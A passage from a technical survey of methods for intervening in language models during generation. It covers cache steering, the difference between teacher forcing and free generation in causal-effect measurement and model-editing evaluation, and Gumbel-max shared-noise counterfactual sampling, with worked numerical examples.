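The finding that Gemma differs looks solid, at least for rhymes. Five prompt pairs are very few, and success at layer 33 ranged from 40% to 90% between pairs, but a steering vector built from 1,000 prompts gave the same pattern. Its newline rates were 85% to 95% in Gemma's layers 30 to 40 and close to zero in the other two models. Because the models wrote freely, these rates measure total effects, and the words before the rhyme may have helped produce it.

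### Four ways to intervene during generation

Ma and Rui changed the prompt. A researcher can also change the activations at one step during generation, add a vector at every step, or edit the cache instead of the activations. The same vector can have quite different effects under these schemes because they leave different keys and values in the cache.

| Scheme | What the cache holds afterwards | How later tokens feel the change |
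|---|---|---|
| Patch to the prompt | Altered entries above the patched layer, at the patched position and often at later prompt positions | Through the cache from the first generated token, and through any token that changes |
| Patch at one decoding step | Normal entries for the prompt, altered ones from that step onwards | Through the logits at that step, then through the cache and the chosen token |
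| Vector added at every decoding step | Altered entries at every generated position | Through a new change at each step, on top of what earlier steps left behind |
| Direct edit to the cache | An edited entry in whichever layers the researcher picks, with the rest of the prompt as before | Through attention to the edited entry at each later step, and through changed tokens |

A prompt patch and a cache edit at the same position can have different effects because they happen at different times. The patch happens while the model is still processing the prompt, so it can change how the model processes the remaining prompt words. In Gemma, this is how a patch to the last word reaches the newline. A cache edit happens after the model has finished processing the prompt. If the researcher edited the last word's cache entry then, the newline's entries would still hold the old rhyme.

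### Editing the cache once

Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025), in *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs*, used a single cache edit to make small models reason step by step. They wrote pairs of prompts containing worked examples. One prompt in each pair included the reasoning and the other gave only the answer. They recorded the keys and values at the last token of each prompt and averaged the differences, which gave vectors $S^k_l$ and $S^v_l$ for every layer $l$. To steer a new prompt, they let the model process it and then changed the cache at one position, in all layers:

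$$K_l^* = K_l + c^k S_l^k, \qquad V_l^* = V_l + c^v S_l^v$$

The coefficients $c^k$ and $c^v$ set the strength of the intervention on the keys and values. In tests on one small Llama model, the best settings were about $c^k = 0.3$ and $c^v = 6$.

The pass that fills the cache also predicts the first new token, so a later edit to the cache entry for the last prompt position cannot affect that prediction. Belitsky and colleagues therefore append a neutral token, such as a newline. The model processes this token after the edit, attends to the edited entry, and predicts the first word of its answer at that token's position.

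Cache steering made the outputs much longer. Llama-3.2-1B averaged 291 tokens instead of 122, and across six models the length grew by a factor of 1.8 to 4. The effect on accuracy is less clear, although Belitsky and colleagues call the improvement consistent. With greedy decoding, cache steering beat the unmodified model in 20 of 24 combinations of model and benchmark. With sampling, it did so in only 14, and it lowered accuracy for five of the six models on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. Many of these differences are no larger than the variation between runs.

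They also compared cache steering with adding an ordinary steering vector at every decoding step. Cache steering was more accurate in 19 of the 24 comparisons that used greedy decoding. They attribute this to the way repeated steering compounds, as each addition passes up through the higher layers and on to later tokens, where it combines with the next addition. By contrast, no later layer transforms the edited cache entry again.

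An edited cache entry stays fixed, but the model attends to it again at every step, and the edit influences the keys and values stored for each new token. The effect of one edit can therefore still build up in the cache, though less directly. An edit can also be too strong. When Belitsky and colleagues steered a 360-million-parameter model towards answers that begin with a strategy, half of the outputs repeated the word "Strategy:" in a loop. They suspect oversteering, because they hadn't tuned the strength for each style.

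As with the story RWKV wrote in French, the length and accuracy figures don't separate the lasting effect of the edit itself from the effect of the text it produced.

### What stays in the cache when steering stops

In *Latent Introspection* (2026), Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues removed the second influence by fixing the text. They gave Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct a conversation whose first exchange they had written in advance. While the model processed that exchange, they added a steering vector for a concept, such as love or programming, to layers 21 to 42. They then removed the vector and asked the model whether someone had injected a concept into its activations. The text was the same with and without the vector, so any difference in the answer had to come through the cached keys and values.

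With only the question in the prompt, the probability of "yes" rose from 0.2% to 0.3%. When the prompt also included a document explaining how cached information could reach later tokens, it rose from 0.8% to 39.9%. The model could also identify, to some extent, which of nine concepts had been used. Random noise of the same size had almost no effect on its answers. The vectors had almost no effect on answers to plain factual questions, but they shifted answers to questions the model tends to get wrong by up to 25.8 percentage points. Part of the effect may therefore be a general shift in answers the model is uncertain about.

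Whether this counts as introspection is disputed. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) accepts that the effects of steering persist in the cache but argues that the model may not recognise them. Tracing an intervention requires only that the effects persist. The result also shows that a researcher could easily miss these effects, since the cache held the altered entries in both conditions but asking the plain question revealed almost nothing.

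### Drift over a long conversation

If altered entries stay in the cache, steering at every step should fill it with them. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) steered Qwen3-8B towards five concepts through 20-turn conversations and kept the cache throughout. Each reply could be up to 300 tokens long, so by the end the cache might hold close to 6,000 positions written under steering. Another language model judged whether each reply was fluent and whether it expressed the concept.

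One of the methods was contrastive activation addition, which builds its vector from a difference of averages, as Paulo and colleagues did. With this method, the share of fluent replies fell from 65% in the first three turns to 13% in the last three, as the model got stuck repeating itself. The share that expressed the concept hardly changed, from 51% to 50%. Xenos and colleagues' own method first removes from the vector the directions that other concepts share. With that method, the share of fluent replies fell from 98% to 83%. The unsteered model stayed at 100%, so the length of the conversation alone didn't cause the declines.

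The altered keys and values may not explain the decline, because the model's earlier replies were also in its context, and a reply full of repeated phrases can lead to more repetition even with a clean cache. The two methods add their vectors in the same way and both leave altered entries behind, so such entries alone aren't enough to ruin the text, and the choice of vector clearly matters. The judge's fluency scores are also a weak measure, since they correlated only weakly (0.19) with those of human raters in a separate test. The judge was stricter than the raters, but a fall from 65% to 13% is too large to dismiss for that reason.

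Clearing the cache between turns would help to identify what causes the decline in fluency. Before each new reply, the researcher would recompute the keys and values from the conversation with steering off, then steer the new reply as usual. If fluency recovered, the altered cache entries were responsible. If it fell as before, the text alone was enough to cause the decline. Xenos and colleagues report no such comparison, so their figures show the drift without identifying its cause.

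### Losing the intervention by accident

The same recomputation can happen unintentionally. Some generation programs run without a cache and process the whole text again for each new token. Suppose a hook changes one activation at the first decoding step and then turns off, as a single-step pyvene intervention can. At the second step, the program recomputes that position from its token without the change. The keys and values there are then normal, so the intervention affects later steps only if it changed the token generated at the first step.

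The mistake is hard to notice because the program gives no error and that one token may still make the text look different. Software that stores a conversation only as text and rebuilds the cache for each turn has the same effect. The researcher can either keep the cache or repeat the patch at the same position in every pass. In their equations, Pal and colleagues repeat the patch, putting the transplanted state back after each new token.

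Without a cache, a hook aimed at "the last position" acts on a new position at every step, which turns what was meant to be a single patch into continuous steering. Programs can also reuse cached entries across prompts to save time, so a baseline run may pick up entries that an earlier intervention altered. Both runs then contain the change, and the measured effect is too small.

A short test catches the first two errors. The researcher fixes the later text, patches a single token position in a layer below the last, and compares the logits a few steps later with those of an unpatched run. If the logits are identical, the program has probably lost the intervention. The researcher then moves the patch to the last layer, where the later logits should match those of the unpatched run, apart from rounding. If they don't, the hook is still acting at steps where it should be off.

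## What does holding later tokens fixed leave out?

Fixing the later text is a good way to check that a patch has reached the cache. But researchers often use the same design to test whether an intervention changes what a model will write, and there it can hide most of the effect or even make it appear to have the wrong sign.

### Total, direct and indirect effects

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, define three kinds of effect for language models, drawing on the computer scientist Judea Pearl's theory of causality. A causal model has outside conditions $u$, here the prompt, and variables that follow from them, here the activations and the output. The researcher changes one variable $Z$ from its ordinary value $z$ to $z'$ and observes an outcome $Y$. The expression $\mathrm{do}(Z=z')$ means that the researcher sets $Z$ to $z'$ regardless of what would normally determine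 it. The total effect lets everything between $Z$ and $Y$ respond:

$$TE = Y(u \mid \mathrm{do}(Z=z')) - Y(u \mid \mathrm{do}(Z=z))$$

For the direct effect, the researcher also resets the variables in between, $M$, to the values $m(u)$ they would have had without the change:

$$DE = Y(u \mid \mathrm{do}(Z=z', M=m(u))) - Y(u)$$

For the indirect effect, $Z$ keeps its ordinary value while $M$ takes the values it would have had under the change.

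McGrath and colleagues measured direct and total effects in a 7-billion-parameter model on 1,209 factual prompts. They replaced the output of one layer with its output on a different prompt. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. They had expected it to be at least as large, because the damage could spread to later layers. When they replaced an attention layer's output, a later attention layer often contributed more to the model's top answer, and the late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the score of that answer, lowered it less. In the middle layers, these two responses together made up for about 70% of the loss.

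A toy example shows how much the direct and total effects can differ. Suppose an output is the sum of a main part, normally 3, and a backup part, which is 0 while the main part is intact and 3 when it is missing. Setting the main part to 0 has a direct effect of −3, because the backup is held at its usual 0. The total effect is 0, because the backup is allowed to change and rises to 3.

These measurements all concern the logits at one token position, so no generated token comes between the intervention and the outcome. To study generation, we can let $Y$ be a later output, such as the tenth word the model writes, and let $M$ be the tokens it writes before that. The state path then counts as direct, even though it runs through many layers and attention heads that McGrath and colleagues would hold fixed. Whether an effect counts as direct therefore depends on which variables the researcher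 holds fixed.

In Pearl's controlled direct effect, the researcher chooses a value and holds the mediator $M$ at it. Under teacher forcing, that value is the supplied text. If the unaltered model wrote that text, the result is also a direct effect in McGrath and colleagues' sense, with the tokens as $M$. If the text is a reference answer from a dataset, it may be something that neither the altered nor the unaltered model ever wrote.

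### One choice between two tokens

Suppose a model writes token A or token B, each with probability 0.5, and then answers a question. It answers "yes" with probability 0.9 after A and 0.2 after B, so its overall probability of "yes" is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55.

An intervention raises the chance of A to 0.8. Through the state path, it also adds 0.02 to the chance of "yes" after either token. Under teacher forcing, the researcher supplies the same token, A or B, in both runs and finds an effect of 0.02. In free generation, the chance of "yes" rises from 0.55 to 0.8 × 0.92 + 0.2 × 0.22 = 0.78, so the total effect is 0.23.

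| Condition | Chance of A | "Yes" after A | "Yes" after B | "Yes" overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.55 |
| Unaltered copy reads the altered model's token | 0.8 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.76 |
| Intervention, state path adds 0.02 | 0.8 | 0.92 | 0.22 | 0.78 |
| Intervention, state path subtracts 0.02 | 0.8 | 0.88 | 0.18 | 0.74 |

The second row gives the indirect effect, 0.21, which acts entirely through the token. If the state path instead subtracts 0.02, the forced effect is −0.02 and the total effect is +0.19. A researcher relying on the forced result would conclude that the intervention makes "yes" less likely, when in use it makes "yes" much more likely. Fixed inputs were similarly misleading for the scalar recurrence, where a change faded under them but grew once the network's state fed back into its input.

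In general, let $P(y)$ be the probability that the unaltered model writes a text $y$, and let $f(y)$ be the probability of the outcome after that text. Let $P'$ and $f'$ be the same quantities under the intervention. Then

$$\text{forced effect at } y = f'(y) - f(y)$$

$$\text{total effect} = \sum_y P'(y)\,f'(y) - \sum_y P(y)\,f(y)$$

The first expression doesn't contain $P$ or $P'$, so teacher forcing ignores any change in which text the model writes.

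In the example, the direct and indirect effects add up to the total because the state path adds the same amount after A and B. Suppose instead that it adds 0.05 after A and subtracts 0.01 after B. The forced effect is then positive if the researcher supplies A and negative if the researcher supplies B. Averaged over the unaltered model's choices, it is still 0.02, and the effect through the token alone is still 0.21. But the total is 0.248, which is 0.018 more than their sum, because the intervention makes A more common and the state path has a positive effect only after A.

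A researcher could calculate the total effect from forced measurements alone by forcing every possible text, multiplying each measurement by the text's probability and adding the results. But twenty choices in a row between two tokens produce more than a million possible texts, and a real vocabulary offers many thousands of tokens at each step. Researchers therefore usually estimate total effects by letting the model generate text.

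### Questions that teacher forcing answers correctly

Teacher forcing is the right method for isolating the state path, as Pearson-Vogel and colleagues did with their fixed conversation.

Holding later tokens fixed also removes sampling noise. Suppose "yes" is the next token after A, and the researcher wants to detect the rise in its probability from 0.90 to 0.92. Counting sampled answers would take about 1,600 runs in each condition for the expected difference to reach two standard errors. A forced run gives the probability directly, so one run per condition is enough. Forced runs are also faster in a transformer, because it can process all positions in parallel.

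If the outcome is the next token, teacher forcing gives the total effect, because there are no later tokens to hold fixed. Many studies that look for the components behind a behaviour use such an outcome. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, scored the next token to estimate how much each connection inside the language model Gemma-2-2b matters for addition. Sun scored the model's more than 79,000 connections separately for 64 kinds of addition problem. Generating many answers for each of these more than five million scores would be impractical.

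Forced runs also give the exact probability that the model writes a particular text word for word. In the example, the intervention raises the probability of A followed by "yes" from 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 to 0.8 × 0.92 = 0.736. The factors come from forced runs, but each product is the probability in free sampling. So a researcher can use teacher forcing to measure how much more likely an intervention makes a particular sentence, but not how much more likely the model becomes to express the same meaning in any wording.

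Similarly, under greedy decoding, if the model's top prediction is correct at every position of a reference answer under teacher forcing, the model will also write that answer when it runs freely from the same prompt. Teacher-forced and free-running tests therefore agree on which answers are completely correct up to the length of the reference, and can differ only on answers that contain errors.

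### Testing edited models with and without the answer

Model editing gives a trained model a new fact without retraining it from scratch, usually by changing a small part of its weights. A changed weight acts at every step of generation, so an edit is more like constant steering than a single patch. For years, researchers commonly tested edits with teacher forcing and reported nearly perfect results.

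Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, tested whether these results hold when the model has to answer by itself. They collected 19,249 questions from three question-answering datasets and edited each model to correct the answers it got wrong. In the main experiments, they applied each edit to a fresh copy of the original model. They tried six editing methods on Llama-2-7b-chat. The edited models answered 38.5% of the questions correctly on average, compared with about 96% on the usual test.

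The new questions were not the main reason for the fall. On ZsRE, an older editing benchmark, the average score across three models also fell, from 95.6% in the customary test to 43.8% in the realistic one. The two tests differ in four ways:

| | Customary test | Realistic test |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The question alone | A short instruction before the question |
| Decoding | Teacher forcing | Free-running generation |
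| End of the answer | Cut at the length of the reference answer | Wherever the model stops |
| Scoring | Share of tokens that match | Correct or incorrect, as judged by another language model |

To separate these causes, Yang and colleagues ran controlled comparisons on Llama-3-8b with five editing methods and 3,000 of the questions. FT-M fine-tunes the model on the new answer. ROME and MEMIT calculate changes to selected feed-forward weights, and WISE stores edits in a separate memory. GRACE leaves the original weights unchanged and adds a lookup table that maps certain internal activations to new ones.

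In the comparison of decoding methods, Yang and colleagues cut every answer at the reference length and scored the share of matching tokens:

| Prompt and decoding | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT | GRACE | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone, forced | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.965 | 0.998 | 0.908 |
| Question alone, free | 1.000 | 0.967 | 0.929 | 0.996 | 0.765 |
| With instruction, forced | 0.937 | 0.930 | 0.907 | 0.412 | 0.838 |
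| With instruction, free | 0.800 | 0.851 | 0.786 | 0.036 | 0.592 |

With the question alone, the gap between forced and free decoding was below 0.04 for every method except WISE. The edit had used this exact prompt, so the models made few mistakes for teacher forcing to correct. Adding only the instruction "Please answer the question" and labels for the question and answer made the gap much larger. ROME fell from 0.930 to 0.851, WISE from 0.838 to 0.592, and GRACE from 0.412 to 0.036.

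Yang and colleagues attribute the gap to error propagation, in which one wrong token can lead to more during free generation. They used greedy decoding, so the two tests must agree on which answers match the reference completely, and the gap comes entirely from partial credit for the other answers. Suppose the reference answer is "Massachusetts Institute of Technology", with one token per word, and the edited model would write "Stanford University in California". The free answer matches none of the four tokens. Under teacher forcing, the model gets the first word wrong, but once it is given "Massachusetts" it can easily predict the other three and score 0.75.

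So the combination of teacher forcing and partial credit inflates the scores. If Yang and colleagues had counted only complete matches, forced and free decoding would have given the same result for the same prompt and answer length.

The partial credit may not come from the edit. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, report that Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 38.1% on the target answers in ZsRE before any editing, which is close to GRACE's forced score of 0.412 with the instruction. The instruction changes the activations that GRACE looks up, so the edit may often have failed to apply, leaving GRACE with roughly the score of an unedited model. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two results come from different questions and different versions of Llama-3, but it is a good reason to test the unedited model in the same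 way and subtract its score.

### What the model writes after the answer

Teacher forcing contributes only part of the fall from about 96% to 38.5%. The controlled comparisons don't divide up that exact figure, because the 38.5% comes from Llama-2-7b-chat and an average over six methods. But they show how much each of the four changes mattered in Llama-3-8b when Yang and colleagues' results are put in order:

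| Test | ROME | WISE |
|---|---|---|
| Customary test | 0.985 | 0.908 |
| Instruction added | 0.930 | 0.838 |
| Free decoding | 0.851 | 0.592 |
| Judged by a language model | 0.783 | 0.482 |
| Model decides when to stop | 0.556 | 0.108 |

For ROME, letting the model decide when to stop lowered the score by 0.227, more than the other three changes together. For WISE, the same change lowered the score by 0.374, compared with 0.246 for free decoding. The effect of each change depends on the order in which the changes are made. Without the instruction, for example, letting the model decide when to stop lowered FT-M's score from 1.000 to 0.202.

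Teacher forcing always cuts the answer off where the reference text ends. But a researcher can also cut a freely generated answer at the reference length, as Yang and colleagues did in their comparison of decoding methods, so fixing the tokens and cutting the answer need separate tests. Cutting the answer hides whether the model would have stopped there, by generating an end marker or another stopping token, and what it would have written if it continued. An edit can change both, and fixing the tokens hides a different part of the token path.

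Asked who won the first Nobel Prize in physics, one edited model wrote "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" and then kept repeating the name. For a question about when April Fools' Day ends at noon, the reference answer is "April 1st", but the edited model wrote "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd". Both outputs count as correct if the test cuts them off at the length of the reference answer.

Some of these failures are more serious than others. Yang and colleagues told the judge to mark repeated answers wrong, so the Röntgen answer fails even though it names the right physicist. Someone checking whether the edit stored the fact might reasonably accept that answer. The repetition would still be a problem in a working product, and teacher forcing can't detect it.

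### When edits accumulate

Yang and colleagues also applied 1,000 successive edits to each of the three models. FT-M then averaged 40.5% in the realistic test, while the other methods together averaged only about 3%. Teacher forcing hid some of this damage too. WISE on Llama-2-7b-chat scored 80.2% in the customary test but only 19.5% in the realistic one, though the two tests again differ in all four ways.

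Jung, Son and Lim (2026), in *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization*, report both forced and free scores after a long series of edits. They compare their own method, GLIME, with several earlier ones. GLIME trains on each new fact while also rehearsing some old ones, and it uses examples of preferred responses to protect the model's general writing ability. The strongest earlier method was AlphaEdit, which tries to keep each edit from disturbing existing knowledge. These are their results on MQuAKE, a set of counterfactual edits such as placing the origin of jazz in Indonesia:

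| Model and method | Edited prompt, forced | Edited prompt, free | Paraphrase, forced | Paraphrase, free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, AlphaEdit | 0.912 | 0.604 | 0.497 | 0.514 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GLIME | 0.937 | 0.830 | 0.806 | 0.800 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AlphaEdit | 0.986 | 0.201 | 0.369 | 0.389 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GLIME | 0.958 | 0.772 | 0.716 | 0.812 |

On Qwen, the choice of test changes which method looks better. AlphaEdit scored slightly higher than GLIME on the edited prompts under teacher forcing, but GLIME succeeded almost four times as often in free generation, where the model writes its own answer.

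Jung and colleagues attribute the gap to teacher forcing, but their two tests also differ in other ways. The forced test scores individual tokens. The free test gives the model a question-and-answer prompt in its official chat format, lets it write up to 16 tokens, and counts the answer as correct if the new fact appears anywhere in it. The free test's scoring can be more lenient, which may be why GLIME's score for paraphrases on Qwen was higher in free generation than under teacher forcing.

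The prompt format probably also contributed to AlphaEdit's fall from 0.986 to 0.201. In free generation, AlphaEdit did better on paraphrases than on the editing prompts, which would be strange if decoding were the only cause. The editing prompts are unfinished sentences, such as "jazz was created in the country of", while the paraphrases are questions and fit the question-and-answer format better. To isolate the effect of decoding, Jung and colleagues would need to keep the prompt and scoring rule the same in both tests, as Yang and colleagues did.

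### Damage to unrelated knowledge

An edit should change one fact and leave the rest of the model's knowledge alone, a property called locality or specificity. In one common test, researchers ask the edited model unrelated questions and use teacher forcing to score the tokens of the reference answers. A stable score is supposed to mean that the edit did no damage.

Liu and colleagues first applied this test to an unedited Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The model answered 2,000 questions from ZsRE, and another language model compared its answers with the references. About a third of the answers agreed. Forced token accuracy was 40.6% on those questions and 37.6% on the rest, where the model had given a different answer. Liu and colleagues attribute the similar accuracy to the way earlier words in an answer help predict later ones, as "Massachusetts" helps predict "Institute of Technology" whatever the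 question was.

They then used MEMIT to make 2,000 edits at once and varied a setting that controls how strongly the method protects other knowledge. Besides forced accuracy, they measured how often the edited model's most probable next token after an unrelated question was the same as the unedited model's:

| Protection of other knowledge | Forced token accuracy | Same top token as before editing |
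|---|---|---|
| No edits | 38.5% | 100% |
| 100 times the usual strength | 39.4% | 82.6% |
| 10 times | 42.2% | 56.0% |
| Usual strength | 43.4% | 43.6% |
| One tenth | 43.1% | 38.4% |
| One hundredth | 42.9% | 29.4% |

Forced accuracy rose after editing but stayed within five percentage points, while the edited model's first choice of word drifted far from the original. Forced accuracy was even more misleading in a comparison of ten editing methods on the same dataset. Adaedit had the highest forced accuracy, 48.0%, but kept the original top token for only 13.8% of the questions.

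Locality concerns the difference between two models, while forced accuracy measures how well each model predicts an answer written by someone else. The two models can predict that answer equally well and still write very different things. This matches the two-token example, where the forced effect was small because the test didn't measure the choice between A and B.

Liu and colleagues propose comparing the two models' next-token distributions at the end of each question, before any answer token. Their measures include KL divergence and the overlap between the models' most probable tokens. These measures closely tracked the strength of the protection, and the overlap in top tokens ranked the ten editing methods almost identically on two datasets.

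This fixes the problem with reference answers, but it covers only the first token. A different first token may be harmless, for instance when one model begins with "The" and the other with a name. Two models can also begin with the same word and then give different answers. The fall to 29.4% therefore shows that the model's behaviour changed, but not how many of its answers became wrong. To find that out, researchers would have to let both models write complete answers and compare the answers' meanings.

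### Optimising a vector on text that cannot change

Researchers also use fixed text to find interventions. They can optimise a steering vector by adding it to a model's activations, measuring how probable a desired answer becomes, and adjusting the vector to raise that probability. Because the text is fixed, they can calculate the gradient with ordinary backpropagation. But the optimisation takes into account only the vector's effects along that text.

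Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026), in *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, tried this on a 3-million-parameter model they had trained on an arithmetic puzzle. The model gets six numbers and a target, such as 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75 with a target of 425. It writes out its calculations, can go back when it reaches a dead end, and finishes with an expression such as (10 × 50) − 75. Without steering, it solves about 71% of the puzzles.

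Nwadike and colleagues kept the model's weights and its written calculations fixed and looked for a vector $v$ that minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(v) = -\frac{1}{|a|}\sum_{t=1}^{|a|} \log p\left(a_t \mid \text{prefix}, a_{<t}, h+v\right)$$

The prefix is the text the model had already written, $a$ is a correct final expression, and $h$ is the activation that receives the vector. Each answer token is scored with the correct earlier answer tokens in place, which is teacher forcing. The researchers chose the vectors with the lowest loss on separate validation data. They then had the steered model solve new puzzles from its own calculations.

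The vectors didn't reliably help. In the best result for steering attention heads, 5 of 256 puzzles changed from wrong to right and 3 changed from right to wrong. If steering were equally likely to help or harm each of these eight puzzles, there would be a 36% chance that at least five improved. Steering at several positions changed more answers, but mostly for the worse.

The fixed prefix may explain the failure. When the model had solved a puzzle incorrectly, Nwadike and colleagues kept its failed calculations as the prefix and used a correct expression as the target. The vector could lower the loss by making that expression more probable after the failed calculations, but not by leading the model to better calculations. In a new attempt, the calculations matter a great deal. In the example puzzle, the model needs only one more step to reach 425 if it starts with 10 × 50 = 500, but several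 more if it starts with 6 × 75 = 450.

However, the experiment doesn't show that the fixed prefix caused the failure. Nwadike and colleagues also tried vectors from linear probes and from the difference between average activations on correct and incorrect attempts. Neither method optimises the probability of a fixed answer, and neither gave a consistent improvement, even though a probe could distinguish correct from incorrect attempts very well by the time they ended. Perhaps no single added vector can improve the model's reasoning. A fairer test would optimise one vector on fixed calculations and another on calculations the steered model writes itself, then compare them on new puzzles.

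Fixed text also restricts where a vector can be optimised. Like a last-layer patch, a vector added at the last of this model's four layers has no effect on later positions when the text is fixed, so the gradient from later answer tokens is zero. Nwadike and colleagues therefore did not optimise vectors at 11 of the 41 possible locations. They still tested the other kinds of vector at those locations in free generation, where a vector can affect later positions by changing the tokens the model generates.

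## How can an intervention's effect be told apart from sampling noise?

Free generation captures the total effect of an intervention, but it also adds randomness if the model samples its words. If a researcher steers such a model and gets a different story, the story might have been different even without the steering.

Suppose a model writes token A with probability 0.6 and token B with probability 0.4. Two independent runs without any intervention choose different tokens 48% of the time. If an intervention lowers the probability of A to 0.58, a run with the intervention and a run without it differ 48.4% of the time. A difference between one such pair of runs is therefore almost no evidence that the intervention had an effect.

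### Greedy decoding, independent rollouts and shared noise

Greedy decoding removes sampling noise, but it can miss a real shift in the probabilities or make a tiny shift look like a complete change. In the example, A is still the top choice at 0.58, so the greedy text stays the same. A drop of the same size, from 0.51 to 0.49, would have switched the token every time.

With independent rollouts, the researcher samples many continuations in each condition and compares the average outcomes, as Ma and Rui did when they counted redirected rhymes. Resampling a model's reasoning from a chosen step uses the same design. This design estimates the total effect on any outcome the researcher can score, but small effects need many runs. Detecting the fall from 0.60 to 0.58 would take about 4,800 runs per condition for the expected difference to reach two standard errors.

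The researcher can also run the two models in pairs that share their random noise. Each run is still an ordinary sample from its own model, so the average difference between paired runs estimates the same total effect, but the shared noise cancels much of the chance variation.

| Design | What it estimates | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | The change in the one text the model writes when it always takes its top choice | Misses any shift that leaves the top choice in place |
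| Independent rollouts | The average change in an outcome over the texts the model might write | Needs many runs to detect a small effect |
| Paired runs with shared noise | The same average change, and how each particular text would have changed | The answer for a particular text depends on how the sampler uses the noise |

### The Gumbel-max trick

To share noise between runs, the researcher needs a sampler that keeps chance separate from the model's probabilities. The Gumbel-max trick provides one. For each token $w$ in the vocabulary, the sampler draws an independent number $g_w$ from the standard Gumbel distribution, which gives a value below $x$ with probability $\exp(-\exp(-x))$. It adds these numbers to the logits $\ell_w$ and chooses the token with the largest sum:

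$$y = \arg\max_w\,(\ell_w + g_w)$$

This reproduces the softmax probabilities exactly. If A's sum is $x$, each other token $w$ has a sum below $x$ with probability $\exp(-e^{\ell_w - x})$. Multiplying these probabilities together and averaging over the possible values of $x$ gives $e^{\ell_A} / \sum_w e^{\ell_w}$, which is A's softmax probability. (Gumbel-Softmax, a smooth version of the same choice, lets gradients pass through it.)

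The logarithms of the probabilities can stand in for the logits, since they differ from them only by a constant. Suppose the sampler draws noise of 0.2 for A and 0.5 for B:

| Probabilities of A and B | Sum for A | Sum for B | Chosen token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 and 0.40 | −0.511 + 0.2 = −0.311 | −0.916 + 0.5 = −0.416 | A |
| 0.58 and 0.42 | −0.545 + 0.2 = −0.345 | −0.868 + 0.5 = −0.368 | A |
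| 0.50 and 0.50 | −0.693 + 0.2 = −0.493 | −0.693 + 0.5 = −0.193 | B |

With this noise, the token changes only when the probability of A falls below about 0.574. An intervention that lowers it to 0.57 therefore changes the token, and the model continues from different text. Lowering it only to 0.58 has no effect through the token path at this step.

The probability of A at which the token switches to B depends on the noise value. Across all possible draws, lowering A's probability from 0.60 to 0.58 changes the token in 2% of pairs, always from A to B. Paired runs share the same noise, so they never differ without an intervention. About 200 pairs are therefore enough to detect the change, whereas independent runs would require about 4,800 per condition.

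The advantage of using the same noise in both runs shrinks as the text gets longer. If an intervention had a 2% chance of switching the token at every step, 60% of pairs of runs would still match after 25 tokens, but only 13% after 100. Once a pair has diverged, the two runs continue from different text, and the same noise no longer keeps them close.

*Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025) uses shared noise to compare different models. On benchmark questions, this required up to 75% fewer samples than independent sampling to reach the same conclusions. But when evaluators chose the better of two responses, the ranking of three or more models could depend on whether the noise was shared or independent, even with unlimited samples.

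A win rate depends on how responses are paired. Suppose one model's answers are worth 0 or 10 points with equal probability, and another model's answers are worth 1 or 11. The average difference is one point however the answers are paired. With independent runs, the better model wins 75% of the time. If shared noise always pairs low scores with low scores, it wins every time. The same applies to interventions, so a researcher who reports how often steered text beats unsteered text should also report how the runs were paired.

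### From shared noise to a causal model

*Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (2019), by Oberst and Sontag, turned the Gumbel-max trick into a causal model for choices among several options. Two groups independently applied it to language models in 2024. In both versions, each token is a fixed function of the model, the earlier text and the noise at that step, so for a given model and prompt, the noise determines the whole output. A researcher can change the model or a word of the text, keep the same noise, and see what the text would have been.

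Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models*, stress that a counterfactual goes further than an ordinary intervention. Sampling from a steered model shows what that model tends to write, while a counterfactual shows how a particular text would have read if the steered model had generated it with the same sampling noise. Greedy decoding after an intervention doesn't produce this counterfactual, because it ignores the noise that went into the original text.

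### Changing one word and replaying the noise

In the simplest case, the researcher controls the sampler from the start. In *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024) save the state of the random number generator before each token. Saving this state takes far less memory than saving a noise value for every vocabulary token at every step. They change one word of the output and regenerate the rest with the original noise at each position.

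Reusing the random seed doesn't work. When the researcher changes a word halfway through, the program treats everything up to that word as the prompt. A random number generator restarted from the seed would then apply the noise from the first position to a token in the middle of the text.

Chatzi and colleagues asked Llama 3 8B-Instruct for a short story about a captain. It wrote about Lyra, who lost everything for the sake of treasure. They then changed her name to "Maeve" in the first sentence and regenerated the rest with the same sampling noise. The next sentence stayed the same, but the story then diverged, and Maeve was reunited with a lost love. With fresh noise, the story diverged after only a few tokens. When they instead deleted the word "trusty" from the description of the ship, only the last few words changed, from a captain haunted by "what-ifs" to one "lost at sea".

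The captain's name evidently affected the ending with this noise, but that doesn't mean the model associates "Maeve" with happy endings. Another draw might have reversed the two endings. Shared noise removes sampling variation but not the model's sensitivity to small changes, so showing that an intervention has a specific effect also requires a control. For example, a researcher could add a random vector of the same size to see how much the text changes after an arbitrary disturbance.

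Chatzi and colleagues then had Llama 3 and Ministral-8B-Instruct answer 2,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations. In each answer, they replaced one randomly chosen token in the first half and, separately, one in the second half. They regenerated the text after each replacement with either replayed or fresh noise, and compared it with the original by edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into another. Replayed noise gave texts closer to the original than fresh noise did for both models and across the sampling settings they tried.

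#### Direct and total effects on a generated income

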